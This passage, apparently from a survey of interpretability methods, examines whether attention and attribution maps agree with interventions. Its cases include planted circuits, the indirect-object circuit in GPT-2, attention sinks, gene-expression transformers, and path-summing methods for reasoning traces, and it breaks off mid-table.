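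InterpBench offers two pieces of evidence that its strictly trained models are more realistic than compiled ones. For the fraction program, the strictly trained network's weights are distributed much more like those of a normally trained network. InterpBench also runs ACDC on compiled, strictly trained and normally trained models for 11 tasks, replaces everything that ACDC rejects with averages, and measures the remaining accuracy. The results for the strictly trained models correlated more closely with those for the normally trained models than the results for the compiled models did.

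This is a reasonable answer to the objection about weights, but not to the one about scale. The InterpBench models are tiny and each runs a single algorithm, whereas a language model runs many at once. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the benchmark as a worst case, arguing that a method that fails here won't be faithful in a large model. But attribution patching may have done poorly because their training produced unusually small gradients, so its failure here doesn't show that it would fail elsewhere. Success on a planted circuit also doesn't prove that a method will work on a larger model, which may combine mechanisms that the small one lacks.

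### The shortage of tests on token maps

Tests of token maps on planted circuits are hard to find. Lindner and colleagues suggested using compiled models to check gradient attribution and causal tracing, but left this to later work. The benchmarks that followed focused on components and the links between them.

The closest research on attention maps uses a known task without a planted circuit. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, trained transformers on Dyck languages, whose strings consist of balanced brackets, such as "[()]" but not "([)]". A programmer would handle this task with a stack, a list of the brackets that are still open, so one would expect a head to attend to the last unclosed bracket. Earlier work had found heads that did this.

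Wen and colleagues prove that a model can solve the task without such a pattern. They consider two-layer transformers whose first layer passes on only each bracket's type and depth. Since a matched pair doesn't affect what comes next, its two brackets have to cancel out. This constrains the attention scores, but uniform attention satisfies the constraint.

For example, in the string "[()", the value vectors might be (1, 0) for "[", (0, 1) for "(" and (0, −1) for ")". A head that attends equally to all three tokens adds (1/3, 0) to the residual stream. The round brackets cancel, leaving only the open square bracket, so a later feedforward block can identify "]" as a possible next token. In longer strings, the vectors would also have to encode depth to determine which bracket to close first.

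Trained models also used such solutions. Models with at least 97% accuracy typically did not show the stack-like pattern. Models with more balanced attention tended to generalize better, and training that rewarded balance improved performance on longer strings.

A uniform map for one of these models may be accurate, like the one for the fraction program. It would be a mistake to trust or reject a map based on whether it looks like a stack. Wen and colleagues know what the models have to compute but not how each one does it, so their results can't show whether a particular map is faithful.

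One direct test would be to compile the river lookup itself into a model. One head would copy each label to the position of its letter, and a head in a later layer would match the label in the question and fetch the letter. The experimenter would then know which links carry information and at which layer the final position reads the answer, and could check whether RIFT's best route picks out the correct layer. This can't be determined from the AUROC or the replacement effects.

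### The indirect-object circuit

Planted circuits are small and artificial, so many researchers instead use a circuit that patching has revealed in an ordinary model. They usually choose the one Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small in 2023 for indirect object identification, the Mary and John task, in which "John" appears twice and the answer is "Mary".

The circuit has 26 attention heads, and its main part works in three stages. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads and induction heads detect that the name has appeared before. The induction heads rely on previous-token heads, which record at each position which token came before it. S-inhibition heads then carry this signal to the last position, where they change the queries of the name-mover heads so that those heads attend less to "John". Finally, the name-mover heads copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output. A few negative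 name-mover heads lower the logit of "Mary".

In *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, O'Neill and Bui (2024) use this circuit as the ground truth for comparing discovery methods. They cite as an advantage of their method that it finds the negative name movers, which other algorithms had struggled to find. Gupta and colleagues object that circuits of this kind have no ground truth, because they don't fully reproduce the model's behavior and may not be its real mechanism. Redundancy and self-repair can also distort the patching results, so a map that disagrees with the circuit may be right.

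Ferrando and Voita's information flow routes contain most of the heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit. These include the previous-token heads, which were important both on the original prompts and on prompts with three different names. This suggests that the model doesn't use the previous-token heads only for the circuit's task.

*Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) tests a more detailed map on the same circuit. Its method, UNPACK, starts from the answer's logit and passes credit backwards through the model in a single run, without any intervention. At each attention head, it divides the credit among the earlier components that contributed to the head's queries, keys and values. It can therefore show both whether and how one head affects another.

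They started the tracing at particular heads in 100 prompts and ranked the earlier heads by the credit they received. The table gives the median rank of the best-placed head of the expected type, with and without the heads in the first layer:

| Link in the circuit | Enters through | Rank without first layer | Rank with first layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-inhibition to name mover | Query | 1 | 3 |
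| Duplicate-token to S-inhibition | Value | 1 | 1 |
| Induction to S-inhibition | Value | 2 | 5 |
| Previous-token to induction | Key | 3 | 7 |

The map also distinguishes between queries and keys. S-inhibition heads rank first among the inputs to the name movers' queries but only tenth among the inputs to their keys, which matches the patching results. This is good agreement for a method that never changes the model, although the ranks are less impressive when the first layer is included.

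First-layer heads get a lot of credit whether or not the model is doing the task. Chen and colleagues checked this with control prompts in which no name repeats, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Paul gave a drink to". When tracing began at the S-inhibition heads, one first-layer head received 13.9% of the credit on the original prompts and 14.4% on the controls. The share for a duplicate-token head in a later layer fell from 4.4% to 0.2%.

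Patching with a control prompt would miss a head that does the same thing in both runs. As in the fraction example, the two methods measure different things, so the map can correctly show that such a head contributes to the answer while the patch correctly shows that it doesn't determine which name the model picks.

UNPACK was harder to judge on a second circuit, which completes a range of years such as "1732 to 17" with a later year. Patching had shown that six heads feed a particular feedforward block. The best of the six had a median rank of 2 among 60 components, but the worst ranked 31st. Six components chosen at random would have a median best rank of about 7, so the map did better than chance at finding at least one of the heads, but it did not recover the whole group.

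### Token credit when no name repeats

The control prompts can also test token scores. In the circuit, the second "John" triggers the suppression of its own name. That token's score for the answer "John" should therefore be lower than the score "Paul" gets for the answer "Paul" in the control prompt, where the model has no repeated name to suppress.

Chen and colleagues measured both amounts in GPT-2 small, as well as the credit that "Paul" gets for the unrelated answer "John", which shows the effect of position alone. In each case, they compared the answer with "Mary". From these three amounts they compute

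$$E=\frac{c_{\text{Paul}\to\text{Paul}}-c_{\text{John}\to\text{John}}}{c_{\text{Paul}\to\text{Paul}}-c_{\text{Paul}\to\text{John}}}$$

where $c$ is the credit and "John" before the arrow is the second "John". If $E$ is 0, the repeated name gets full credit for copying itself. If $E$ is 1, suppression has removed all of that credit except what the position would get anyway. The table gives credit as a percentage of all positive credit in the prompt:

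| Map | "Paul" for "Paul" | "Paul" for "John" | Second "John" for "John" | $E$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information flow routes | 7.2 | 7.2 | 4.8 | Undefined |
| CP-LRP | 73.9 | 2.5 | 26.2 | 0.67 |
| AttnLRP | 54.5 | −4.3 | 2.1 | 0.89 |
| UNPACK | 23.9 | 8.7 | 7.3 | 1.09 |

AttnLRP and CP-LRP both pass a score backwards from the answer using fixed rules for each kind of layer. CP-LRP treats the attention weights as constants, while AttnLRP also accounts for how they depend on the input. The circuit suppresses "John" partly by changing where the name-mover heads attend, so CP-LRP should miss some of the suppression. Its lower $E$ fits this prediction. But Chen and colleagues warn that a higher $E$ does not make a map better, because the circuit shows that suppression happens but not how much credit it should remove.

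They also say that all four maps capture some suppression, since the second "John" always gets less credit than "Paul". That conclusion is too strong for information flow routes, whose scores don't depend on the answer. The scores would be the same for the answer "Mary", so the drop from 7.2 to 4.8 can't show that the model suppressed "John" in particular.

Even UNPACK gives the second "John" positive credit for the answer "John" in GPT-2 small. A reader who saw only this map would wrongly conclude that the word supports that answer, when it actually helps suppress it. Chen and colleagues explain that the score combines copying with suppression, and that only comparison with the control prompt separates the two. In three of the five Pythia models they tested, the credit was clearly negative (−18% to −40%), but in the other two it was slightly positive.

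A standard removal test did not distinguish maps that depend on the answer from maps that don't. Chen and colleagues blanked out tokens in 300 ordinary sentences, once starting with the most important and once starting with the least important, and measured the gap between the two deletion curves. UNPACK scored 0.085, information flow routes 0.084, AttnLRP 0.066 and CP-LRP 0.049. The two best maps were almost tied, although one of them gives the same scores whichever name the reader asks about.

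## Plausible maps that interventions contradicted

It is rarely possible to tell from a single removal-test score why a map misled someone, so this section looks at particular cases in which a map looked sensible and an intervention appeared to contradict it. Some maps were wrong about influence. Others recorded attention correctly, but readers concluded too much from them. Some interventions did not test what the researchers wanted to know.

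| Cause | What a reader wrongly concludes | Test that identifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Attention without content | The model draws on what the most-attended token holds | Shrink that token's value vector and leave the attention weights alone |
| Association without use | The model relies on the relations its attention reflects | Ablate the heads and measure the model's own output on the task |
| Mixing | The highlighted word supplied the information | Replace each word in the input separately |
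| Influence through queries and keys | A token that contributes no content has no effect | Replace the token twice, with attention free and with attention frozen |
| Dependence on the model | A map that worked on one model will work on another | Repeat the intervention check on each model |

### Attention without content

A head's attention weights must add up to one, so the head has to assign weight to some token even when nothing in the text is relevant. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) explains that models put the surplus weight on the first token, whose value vector is close to zero. Researchers call such tokens attention sinks.

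Suppose a head at the end of the river prompt puts 0.90 of its attention on the first "river", 0.08 on "M" and 0.02 on "K". Suppose also that the value vectors, after the output matrix, all lie along one line, so that a single number describes each of them:

| Token | Attention weight | Value | Weight × value | Share of the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "river" | 0.90 | −0.02 | −0.018 | −7% |
| "M" | 0.08 | 3 | 0.240 | 99% |
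| "K" | 0.02 | 1 | 0.020 | 8% |

The head's output is the sum of the fourth column, 0.242. A map of the weights would show little except "river", although nearly all of the output comes from "M".

The last column is the contribution weight, which Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, propose as a better measure than the attention weight. For vectors that point in different directions, the definition is

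$$c_{ij}=\frac{\langle o_i,\ a_{ij}\tilde v_j\rangle}{\lVert o_i\rVert^2}$$

where $\tilde v_j$ is the value vector of token $j$ after the output matrix, $o_i$ is the output at position $i$, and the angle brackets are an inner product. The shares add up to one, and a token with a negative share works against the output. In Llama-3.1-8B, attention weights alone explained only 5.5% of the variance in these shares. Leaving out the first token raised the figure to 45%, and multiplying each weight by how closely the value vector lines up with the output raised it to 83%.

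Those percentages compare two measures from the same run, so Cunningham and Muça Cirone also intervened on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They set value vectors to zero in the order each measure ranked them and recorded how much worse each model predicted text. Contribution weights identified the important tokens better than raw attention did at every removal rate. The main test did not zero the sinks, so sinks alone cannot explain why raw attention did worse. But zeroing a value vector removes exactly what a contribution weight measures, which gives that measure an advantage over maps of other kinds of influence.

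An early documented case comes from BERT, whose heads attend heavily to the separator token. Kobayashi and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment in which Clark and colleagues changed the size of those attention weights and found that BERT's predictions of missing words stayed the same.

The most detailed case comes from models that answer questions about images. Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, looked for image tokens that lie outside the object in question but receive at least 100 times the attention they would get if it were spread evenly across the image. Qwen3-VL-8B had about four of these tokens per image. In the layer where they were strongest, they received 66% of the attention from the question to the image. On a heat-map, the model would therefore appear to have looked at a few patches of background.

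Zhang and colleagues found that the keys of these tokens point in nearly the same direction as the key of the main sink in the text. They removed the resemblance with the edit

$$k_j\leftarrow k_j-\left(\langle k_j,\hat u\rangle-\mathrm{median}_{j'}\langle k_{j'},\hat u\rangle\right)\hat u$$

where $k_j$ is the key of the image token, $\hat u$ is the direction of the text sink's key, and the median runs over all the image tokens. The edit leaves queries and values unchanged. It had these effects on the four models that had strong sinks and could attend to the whole prompt in every layer:

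| Model | Largest share held by one image token | Images where the top token lies on the object | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.25 → 0.04 | 0% → 47% | 0.73 → 0.73 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.24 → 0.05 | 0% → 41% | 0.73 → 0.73 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.34 → 0.05 | 0% → 72% | 0.71 → 0.68 |
| Pixtral-12B | 0.57 → 0.02 | 0% → 16% | 0.50 → 0.50 |

The answers hardly changed even though the map changed completely. In the layers where the sinks were strongest, they received 29–77% of the attention within the image but contributed only 3–16% of the length of the attention output.

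In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues cropped the region that received the most attention and showed it to the model again while it was reasoning. For Qwen3-VL-8B, on a benchmark of small details in large pictures, the crop missed the object in 78% of cases with the misleading raw map and in 10% with the edited one.

The object gained no attention from the edit and moved to the top of the map only because the sinks no longer outranked it. This doesn't fully support their conclusion that the edited map again shows where the model looks. A map that highlights the object is plausible, but nobody removed the highlighted patches to see whether the answer depended on them.

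### Sinks that matter

Sinks do affect predictions. When Cunningham and Muça Cirone gradually shrank the first token's value vector to zero in layers 2 to 30 of Llama-3.1-8B, the model's predictions became steadily worse. They suggest that this vector, which points slightly away from those of the other tokens (average cosine about −0.2), cancels the sum of many small contributions from tokens the head doesn't need.

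This result is compatible with the image experiment. When Zhang and colleagues edited the image sinks, the freed attention went to the text sink, whose value vector points in the same direction, so the head received almost the same vector from a different token. The model may need a sink but not that particular image patch.

The result depends heavily on the choice of intervention. In the example with three tokens, setting the value of "river" to zero changes the head's output from 0.242 to 0.260. Attention knockout, which cuts the attention to "river", rescales the other weights to 0.8 and 0.2 and raises the output to 2.6, more than ten times the original. An experimenter who used attention knockout would conclude that "river" is by far the most important token. The token is important because it absorbs unused attention, but its content contributes almost nothing to the head's output.

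Some sinks have content that the model uses. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a sink with a large value vector can dominate a head's output at many positions. Gemma-4 seems to be such a case. In most of its layers, a position can attend only to a limited stretch of preceding tokens, and the image often separates the question from the text sink. A few image tokens then become sinks, but their value vectors are of ordinary size and dominate the attention output. The key edit changed the 12-billion-parameter model's predictions far more than those of the other models, even though it barely reduced the largest attention share (from 0.15 to 0.13). Since the edit did not remove the sinks, the sizes of the value vectors are better evidence that Gemma-4 uses them. Routinely deleting the most-attended tokens from a map would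 remove real influence in this model.

### Sinks in rollout pictures

Rollout multiplies the effect of a sink across layers. Suppose every position in a decoder puts 0.8 of its attention on the first token in every layer. With a residual weight of one half, each layer moves 40% of the remaining weight to the first token, which attends only to itself and so keeps whatever it receives. After $L$ layers, the share left on all the other tokens is $0.6^L$, which for 28 layers is about 0.0000006, whatever the text. Averaging attention over the layers would still leave them 20%. This effect adds to the advantage early tokens have from their greater number of routes.

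Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models*, drew rollout pictures for different texts in Qwen2-1.5B and Llama-3.2-3B. The pictures looked much the same for every text, with nearly all the weight on a few unimportant tokens. To find out why, they split rollout by the number of times a route passes through attention:

$$\prod_{\ell=1}^{L}\left(A^\ell+I\right)=\sum_{k=0}^{L}\binom{L}{k}\hat A^{(k)}$$

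Here the layers multiply in the same order as before, and $\hat A^{(k)}$ is the average over all routes with exactly $k$ attention steps. With $k=1$, it is the attention averaged over layers. There are $\binom{L}{k}$ routes with $k$ attention steps, so routes with many steps dominate the total. The sinks were weakest in the pictures for one step and stronger in those for two.

Liang and colleagues then trained an image classifier to recognise which text a map came from, using maps from several language models, and tested it on maps from a model not used in training. For Qwen2-1.5B, it identified the text from 27.9% of the rollout maps, 52.6% of the one-step maps and 76.5% of the three-step maps. These accuracies measure how much a map reflects the particular text and how similar it looks across models, not whether the map is faithful. But a map that is nearly the same for unrelated texts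 can't be used to identify what any one answer depends on, so comparing the maps of two unrelated prompts is a useful check that requires no intervention.

In this case the error comes from the formula. Each layer's attention weights may be accurate, but multiplying them counts attention that transfers almost nothing as if it transferred information.

### Association without use

Some maps are especially convincing because they agree with established facts. Biologists train transformers on measurements of gene activity in single cells, with genes as the tokens. Strong attention from one gene to another can seem to show that the model has learned that one regulates the other and uses this to predict what happens when a gene is switched off.

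Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, tested this idea on Geneformer, which has 18 layers of 18 attention heads. He first compared the attention in each head with a database of known regulatory relations. The best five heads had an AUROC of 0.70–0.75, compared with an average of 0.58 across all 324 heads. He then took data from experiments that had reduced the activity of 280 genes, one at a time, in a human cell line. For each gene, he used attention scores to predict which other genes would change, with an AUROC of 0.704.

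He made three types of intervention to see whether the "regulatory" heads were responsible for this score:

| Intervention | Where | AUROC afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Setting heads to zero | Top 5 / 10 / 20 / 50 heads | 0.704 / 0.704 / 0.703 / 0.701 |
| | 20 random heads | 0.697 |
| | All heads in layer 14 | 0.704 |
| Making attention uniform | Top 5 / 10 heads | 0.704 / 0.703 |
| | 10 random heads | 0.701 |
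| Setting feedforward blocks to zero | Layer 15, or layers 13 to 15 | 0.704 |
| | Layer 8 | 0.699 |

Removing even 50 of the top heads caused no significant drop, while removing 20 random heads did. Kendiukhov interprets this as distributed redundancy, meaning that the signal is spread over the whole network and no small group of heads is essential. He suggests that the relevant computation happens in the value vectors and feedforward blocks instead of the attention patterns.

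The interventions are weaker evidence for that reading than they seem. The random control is unstable, since removing 50 random heads had no significant effect either. There is also a problem with the score. The baseline of 0.704 is the AUROC of the attention map in layer 13, and the paper lists attention as the source of the scores in the ablation tests. If Kendiukhov also read those scores from layer 13, then changes to layers 14 and 15 or to the feedforward block in layer 13 could not affect them, because all of these come after layer 13's attention. The unchanged results would then follow from the order of the calculation and would not be evidence for or against redundancy.

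More importantly, a score of this kind measures whether one attention map still predicts the experiment after an ablation, not whether the model's own predictions get worse. Kendiukhov checked that his interventions changed the model's output. Disturbing the top heads changed it 23 times as much as disturbing the same number of random heads, so the top heads may matter a good deal to the model, though it is unclear for what.

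His strongest evidence against the map is a comparison with simple gene statistics, not an intervention. The variance of a gene's activity, which can be calculated without a model, predicted the changes with an AUROC of 0.881. Three simple statistics for each gene together reached 0.895, and adding attention lowered this by 0.0004. In a second cell line, attention clearly outperformed a correlation between genes (0.747 versus 0.658), but again added almost nothing to the gene statistics. Some genes respond to almost any disturbance, and attention partly reflects which genes those are.

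The map contains some real biological information, so the main error is inferring that the model must use it to predict the effects of a disturbance. The interventions do not show whether it does. A better test would reduce one gene's activity in the model's input, record how the predictions for other genes change, and compare those changes with and without the top heads.

### Mixing

By the middle layers, the vector at a word's position holds information from other words. Factual recall is a well-studied example. A model should complete "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". A map of the later layers may highlight "Music" but not "Beats", even though "Music" alone can't identify the owner, since "Amazon Music is owned by" has a different answer.

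*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) applied causal tracing to such prompts in GPT-2 XL, adding the noise to every subject token. Over about 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the answer's probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the vector at the subject's last token after layer 15 of 48 recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring vectors at the earlier subject tokens recovered much less.

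In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) used attention knockout to stop the final position from attending to the subject in a band of middle and upper layers. The probability of the answer fell by up to 60%. In their account, facts about the subject accumulate at its last token in the early layers, and attention heads in later layers extract the answer from there.

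Both experiments are consistent with a map that highlights the position of "Music", but neither shows that the word "Music" matters more than "Beats". Causal tracing adds noise to both words at once, so it can't separate their effects. Restoring only "Beats" would probably do little, because the model needs both words. Treating the tracing result as a score for each word would be the same mistake as reading the map that way.

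Replacing "Beats" in the input directly tests whether the answer depends on it. To confirm that mixing explains the disagreement, the experimenter can then patch the position of "Beats" at each layer with vectors from the Amazon prompt. If information from "Beats" moves to "Music", patching "Beats" should have a large effect in the first layers and a small one later, while the effect of patching "Music" should grow. The layer where the two effects cross shows where a position's score in the map stops reflecting the influence of the word at that position.

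Two later studies weakened another conclusion from causal tracing, about where the model stores facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that the size of the tracing effect in a layer gave almost no information about how well editing that layer would change the fact. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, replaced the noise with another subject's name. The peak in the feedforward blocks at the last subject token, which had suggested that these blocks store the fact, became much weaker. Neither result contradicts the simpler claim that the subject's last position carries information about the whole name.

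The map and the interventions can both be right here, because both describe positions inside the model. The mistake is to assume that a position in layer 15 still represents the word that was input at that position.

### Influence through queries and keys

A token can also change an answer by changing where a head attends, without passing on its own content. The label "river" does this in the lookup.

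Suppose the late head puts 0.8 of its attention on "M", 0.1 on "K" and 0.1 on tokens with no effect. The value at "M" raises the lead of "M" over "K" by 5 per unit of attention, and the value at "K" lowers it by 5, so the head contributes a lead of 4 − 0.5 = 3.5. If we replace the first "river" with "cloud", the key at "M" no longer matches the question, the weight on "M" drops to 0.1, the same as on "K", and the lead falls to zero. But if we make this replacement and keep the attention weights from the original run, the lead stays at 3.5 because the value at "M" hasn't changed.

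For one head, we can write the change in output as two terms:

$$\sum_j a'_jv'_j-\sum_j a_jv_j=\sum_j a_j\left(v'_j-v_j\right)+\sum_j\left(a'_j-a_j\right)v'_j$$

where the primes mark the run with the replaced token. The first term is the effect of changed content under the original attention. It is zero in this example. The second term is the effect of changed attention, and it accounts for the whole loss of 3.5. A map that holds attention fixed covers only the first term, so even perfect arithmetic would give "river" a score of zero for its effect through this head.

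To test for this, the experimenter replaces the token twice, once with attention free to change and once with all the attention weights frozen at their original values. A large difference between the two effects means the token works by redirecting attention. The exact split depends on which run supplies the values in the second term, and the frozen pattern may be one that no natural prompt would produce, so it's better to treat the difference as a diagnosis than a precise measurement.

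The suppression of "John" in the Mary and John circuit works partly this way, and a map that treated attention as constant recovered less of the suppression than one that let it vary. The experiments on image sinks add direct evidence that a key alone can control attention. On 20 images, Zhang and colleagues removed the text sink's direction from the keys of the image sinks, and the image sinks' share of the attention within the image fell to zero. Removing a random direction had no effect. They then gave eight random image tokens the text sink's key, and these tokens received 91–97% of the attention within the image. With a random key of the same length, they received at most 9%.

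That shows that keys control where the model attends, which is only partial evidence that they influence its answers. In the four models with full attention, redirecting attention from one sink to another left the answers almost unchanged. A token's key affects the answer only if the attention it attracts or releases changes which content the head receives, as it does when "cloud" replaces "river".

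If a map that holds attention fixed is meant to show what the answer depends on, missing such a token is an error in its formula. The same map can still accurately show which tokens supplied the content.

### Dependence on the model

A map may pass an intervention test on one model and fail on another with the same design. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (Kang, Anzaku and colleagues, 2025) compares three versions of a vision transformer that uses 196 tokens per image. One was trained on labelled images, DINO was trained without labels to match the output of a second network, and MAE was trained to reconstruct missing parts of images.

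They removed each token in turn and measured how far the model's confidence in the correct class fell. From these effects, they computed two scores per image. One divides the average effect outside the object by the average effect inside it, and the other does the same with the largest effects. A score above 1 suggests that the model relies on the background. They then computed both scores from attention maps instead and correlated the two sets of results over about 39,000 images:

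| Training | Average score, images all three models got right | Average score, other images | Maximum score, images all three models got right | Maximum score, other images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 0.228 | 0.168 | 0.308 | 0.235 |
| DINO | 0.806 | 0.825 | 0.613 | 0.591 |
| MAE | 0.329 | 0.584 | 0.288 | 0.395 |

Attention is a reasonable substitute for removing tokens when measuring how much DINO relies on the background, but it isn't reliable for the other two models. Grad-CAM, a popular gradient-based heat map, did worse in nearly every case, and its correlations never exceeded 0.331.

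These Pearson correlations compare one number per image rather than the maps token by token. Suppose removing the two tokens on an object has effects of 4 and 0, and removing the two background tokens has an effect of 1 each. An attention map with 0 and 4 on the object and 1 and 1 on the background gives the same two scores, although it ranks the object's tokens in the wrong order. The high values for DINO therefore don't show that its attention maps identify the right patches.

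The low values for the other models may not be due entirely to attention either. Kang and colleagues also compared token removal with adding noise to the object or the background on 4,375 images, counting how often the two interventions agreed on whether the model relied more on the background. Using the average score, they agreed on 79.5% of images for DINO, 65.8% for MAE and 59.5% for the model trained on labels. Agreement between the interventions was thus also highest for DINO. Part of the difference between the models may therefore come from how stable the reference effects are, which can't be determined by comparing attention with a single intervention.

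Masking the 20 tokens with the largest measured effects lowered MAE's confidence by only 0.08 on average, compared with 0.20 for the model trained on labels and 0.21 for DINO. Because MAE has learned to fill in missing patches, it may lose little when any one of them disappears, so the effects of removing single patches could understate how much it relies on them.

The cause of the poor match is still unknown. Attention sinks are probably not the reason, because Kang and colleagues did not see the outlier tokens that dominate attention in some other vision transformers. They mention mixing across layers as a general reason for caution, but mixing would have to differ between the three models to explain these results, and all three have the same layers.

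Validating attention on DINO would not justify relying on it for the other two models. Averaged attention was also inconsistent across language models, doing badly in Phi-3.5-Mini after working well in some others. Checking a sample of images by removing each token in turn takes 196 extra runs per image, and researchers would need to repeat the check whenever they change the model or how they train it.

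## Maps across generated reasoning steps

Many current models write out long reasoning before they answer, and each word becomes part of the input for the words after it. A prompt token can therefore affect the answer mainly through that reasoning. A map that scores only the token's direct effect on the answer will miss most of that influence.

### Adding up the paths through the text

Suppose a model reads the river prompt, writes "The river record holds M", and then answers "M". An attribution method scores the link from the river record to the written sentence at 0.8, the link from that sentence to the answer at 0.9, and the direct link from the record to the answer at 0.1. The rest of the prompt has a link of 0.2 to the sentence and none to the answer.

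A map of direct links gives the record a score of 0.1, but the path through the written sentence adds 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, for a total of 0.82. The rest of the prompt gets 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18.

For longer texts, let $W_{ij}$ be the direct link from token $i$ to a later token $j$. The matrix $W^2$ then holds the sums over all paths with two links, $W^3$ the sums over paths with three, and so on. For $T$ tokens, the total is

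$$R=W+W^2+\dots+W^{T-1}=(I-W)^{-1}-I$$

The series ends because links only run forward. A path can visit each token at most once, so it has at most $T-1$ links, and $W^T$ contains only zeros. In the example, no path has more than two links, so the sum stops at $W^2$.

When we multiply 0.8 by 0.9, we assume that each link keeps its strength when the others change. Whether 0.82 predicts anything about the model depends on which experiment we compare it with.

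### Keeping the written reasoning or rewriting it

Suppose a model answers "M" with a probability of 0.98, and an experimenter then replaces "M" with "T" in the prompt. The experimenter can keep the model's earlier sentence, "The river record holds M", and measure only the answer, or let the model write a new sentence. With the old sentence in place, the probability of answering "M" might fall only to 0.90, because the sentence still contains that letter. If the model writes a new sentence, it will probably write "T", and the probability of answering "M" might fall to 0.02. The direct effect is then 0.08 and the total effect is 0.96.

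With $x$ for the prompt, $r$ for the reasoning and $y$ for the answer, the model's overall chance of giving an answer is

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_r p(r\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,r)$$

Rewriting lets both factors change. Keeping the reasoning tests only the last factor, for the one $r$ that the model happened to write.

Influence is "direct" here if it remains when the words of the kept sentence are held fixed. Some of it can still pass through the vectors at that sentence's positions, because they attend to the prompt and change when it does.

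An experimenter who keeps the text can also score the whole response instead of the answer alone:

$$\log p(r,y\mid x)=\log p(r\mid x)+\log p(y\mid x,r)$$

After the change to "T", the model is unlikely to write the old sentence, so this score falls sharply. The score therefore measures the prompt's influence on the reasoning, but not whether the answer depends on that reasoning. Changing a prompt sentence that led only to a digression would lower the score too.

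### CAGE

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) uses a method called CAGE to sum paths between sentences. CAGE starts from any map that scores how earlier text affects a newly written sentence. It sets negative scores to zero and divides the scores going into each written sentence by their total, so they add up to one. Links run only into sentences the model wrote, so prompt sentences have no links to each other.

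The final scores are equivalent to the results of a random walk backwards from the answer. At each sentence the model wrote, the walk moves to one of that sentence's sources with probability equal to the normalized link, and it stops when it reaches the prompt. A prompt sentence's score is the chance that the walk ends there, which is 0.82 for the river record and 0.18 for the rest of the prompt. However, normalizing the links discards their absolute strength. Raw links of 0.08 and 0.02 also become 0.8 and 0.2, so all of a sentence's credit goes back to this prompt even if the model would have written that sentence after almost any prompt.

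Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE by deletion. They replaced prompt sentences with end-of-sequence tokens, starting with the highest-scoring, and tracked the probability of the original output while keeping the generated text fixed. They compared CAGE with the direct versions of five maps, using two datasets, two 8-billion-parameter models and two versions of the deletion score. CAGE did better in all 40 comparisons, by an average of 11% and a maximum of 30%. On arithmetic word problems, it again did better in all 40 comparisons, by an average of 16%.

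The 40 comparisons are not independent, because they reuse the same prompts and the two scores are closely related. Some of the differences are tiny, such as 0.185 against 0.184. In one dataset, where the task is to list some of the facts in the prompt, Walker and Ewetz supplied the response, so CAGE traces text that the model didn't generate.

The largest gains raise a question about what the deletion test measures. One of the five maps scores each prompt sentence by replacing it with end-of-sequence tokens and measuring how much the log-probability of the explained output drops. This map should be hard to improve on because the deletion test makes the same replacement, but on multi-step questions with Qwen 3 8B, CAGE lowered the area under the deletion curve from this map's 0.305 to 0.230.

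One possible reason is that sentences interact when several are missing, so their separate effects predict their joint effect poorly. Another is that the "original output" in the test includes the reasoning, while the direct map explained only the final sentence. CAGE would then have an advantage because it counts influence on the reasoning, which the test also scores. Summing the direct scores over the whole response would make the comparison fairer.

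The average gain of 40% in the paper's abstract comes from a different test on the word problems, to which Walker and Ewetz had added irrelevant sentences. The test counts a relevant sentence as covered if its share of the credit is between half and one and a half times an equal share. With four relevant sentences, for example, each needs between 12.5% and 37.5%. CAGE did better in 17 of 20 comparisons, but the test does not show whether the model relied equally on the relevant sentences.

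Normalizing the links matters when they come from deletions. In a check on 100 prompts with Qwen 3 14B, the area was 0.139 with normalized links and 0.183 with links that were only non-negative, which was no better than the direct map's 0.179. Without normalization, the sums can grow so large that one sentence outweighs the rest. Walker and Ewetz say that relaxing the constraints consistently makes the results worse, but for a map based on attention and gradients in the 8B model, the area was slightly lower without normalization (0.346 against 0.351).

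### VTRACE

*Tracing the Evidence* applies the same sum to models that reason about images, using tokens instead of sentences. Its method, VTRACE, scores the direct link from one token to a later one by how closely the vector the earlier token contributes aligns with the total attention update at the later token, averaged over layers. It keeps only positive contributions.

Direct links mostly lead to nearby text. With direct links alone, on average, 22% of a generated token's credit went to the token just before it and 58% to the 20 tokens before it. When VTRACE summed all paths, the preceding token received 5%, and tokens more than 20 positions back received 75%. The image's share of the credit for the answer rose from 0.7% with direct links to 1.6% with paths of up to two links, 6.2% with up to eight, and 8.5% with all paths.

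Those figures describe only how the map changed. To test the map by deletion, the researchers blurred image patches and replaced question tokens with padding, in order of their scores, and measured the likelihood of the whole original response. For the insertion test, they started with a fully degraded input and restored the most important tokens first. When they ranked image and text tokens together, VTRACE improved the average insertion score by 7.1% and the average deletion score by 18.0% over the best competing map on each of six benchmarks. For image tokens alone, the average improvements were 6.8% and 9.3%. VTRACE also did better than its competitors on responses that ended in a wrong answer, a case that the SQuAD test of RIFT left out.

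A comparison of VTRACE with and without the longer paths isolates the effect of the sum better than a comparison with other maps:

| Tokens ranked | Test | Direct links only | All paths |
|---|---|---|---|
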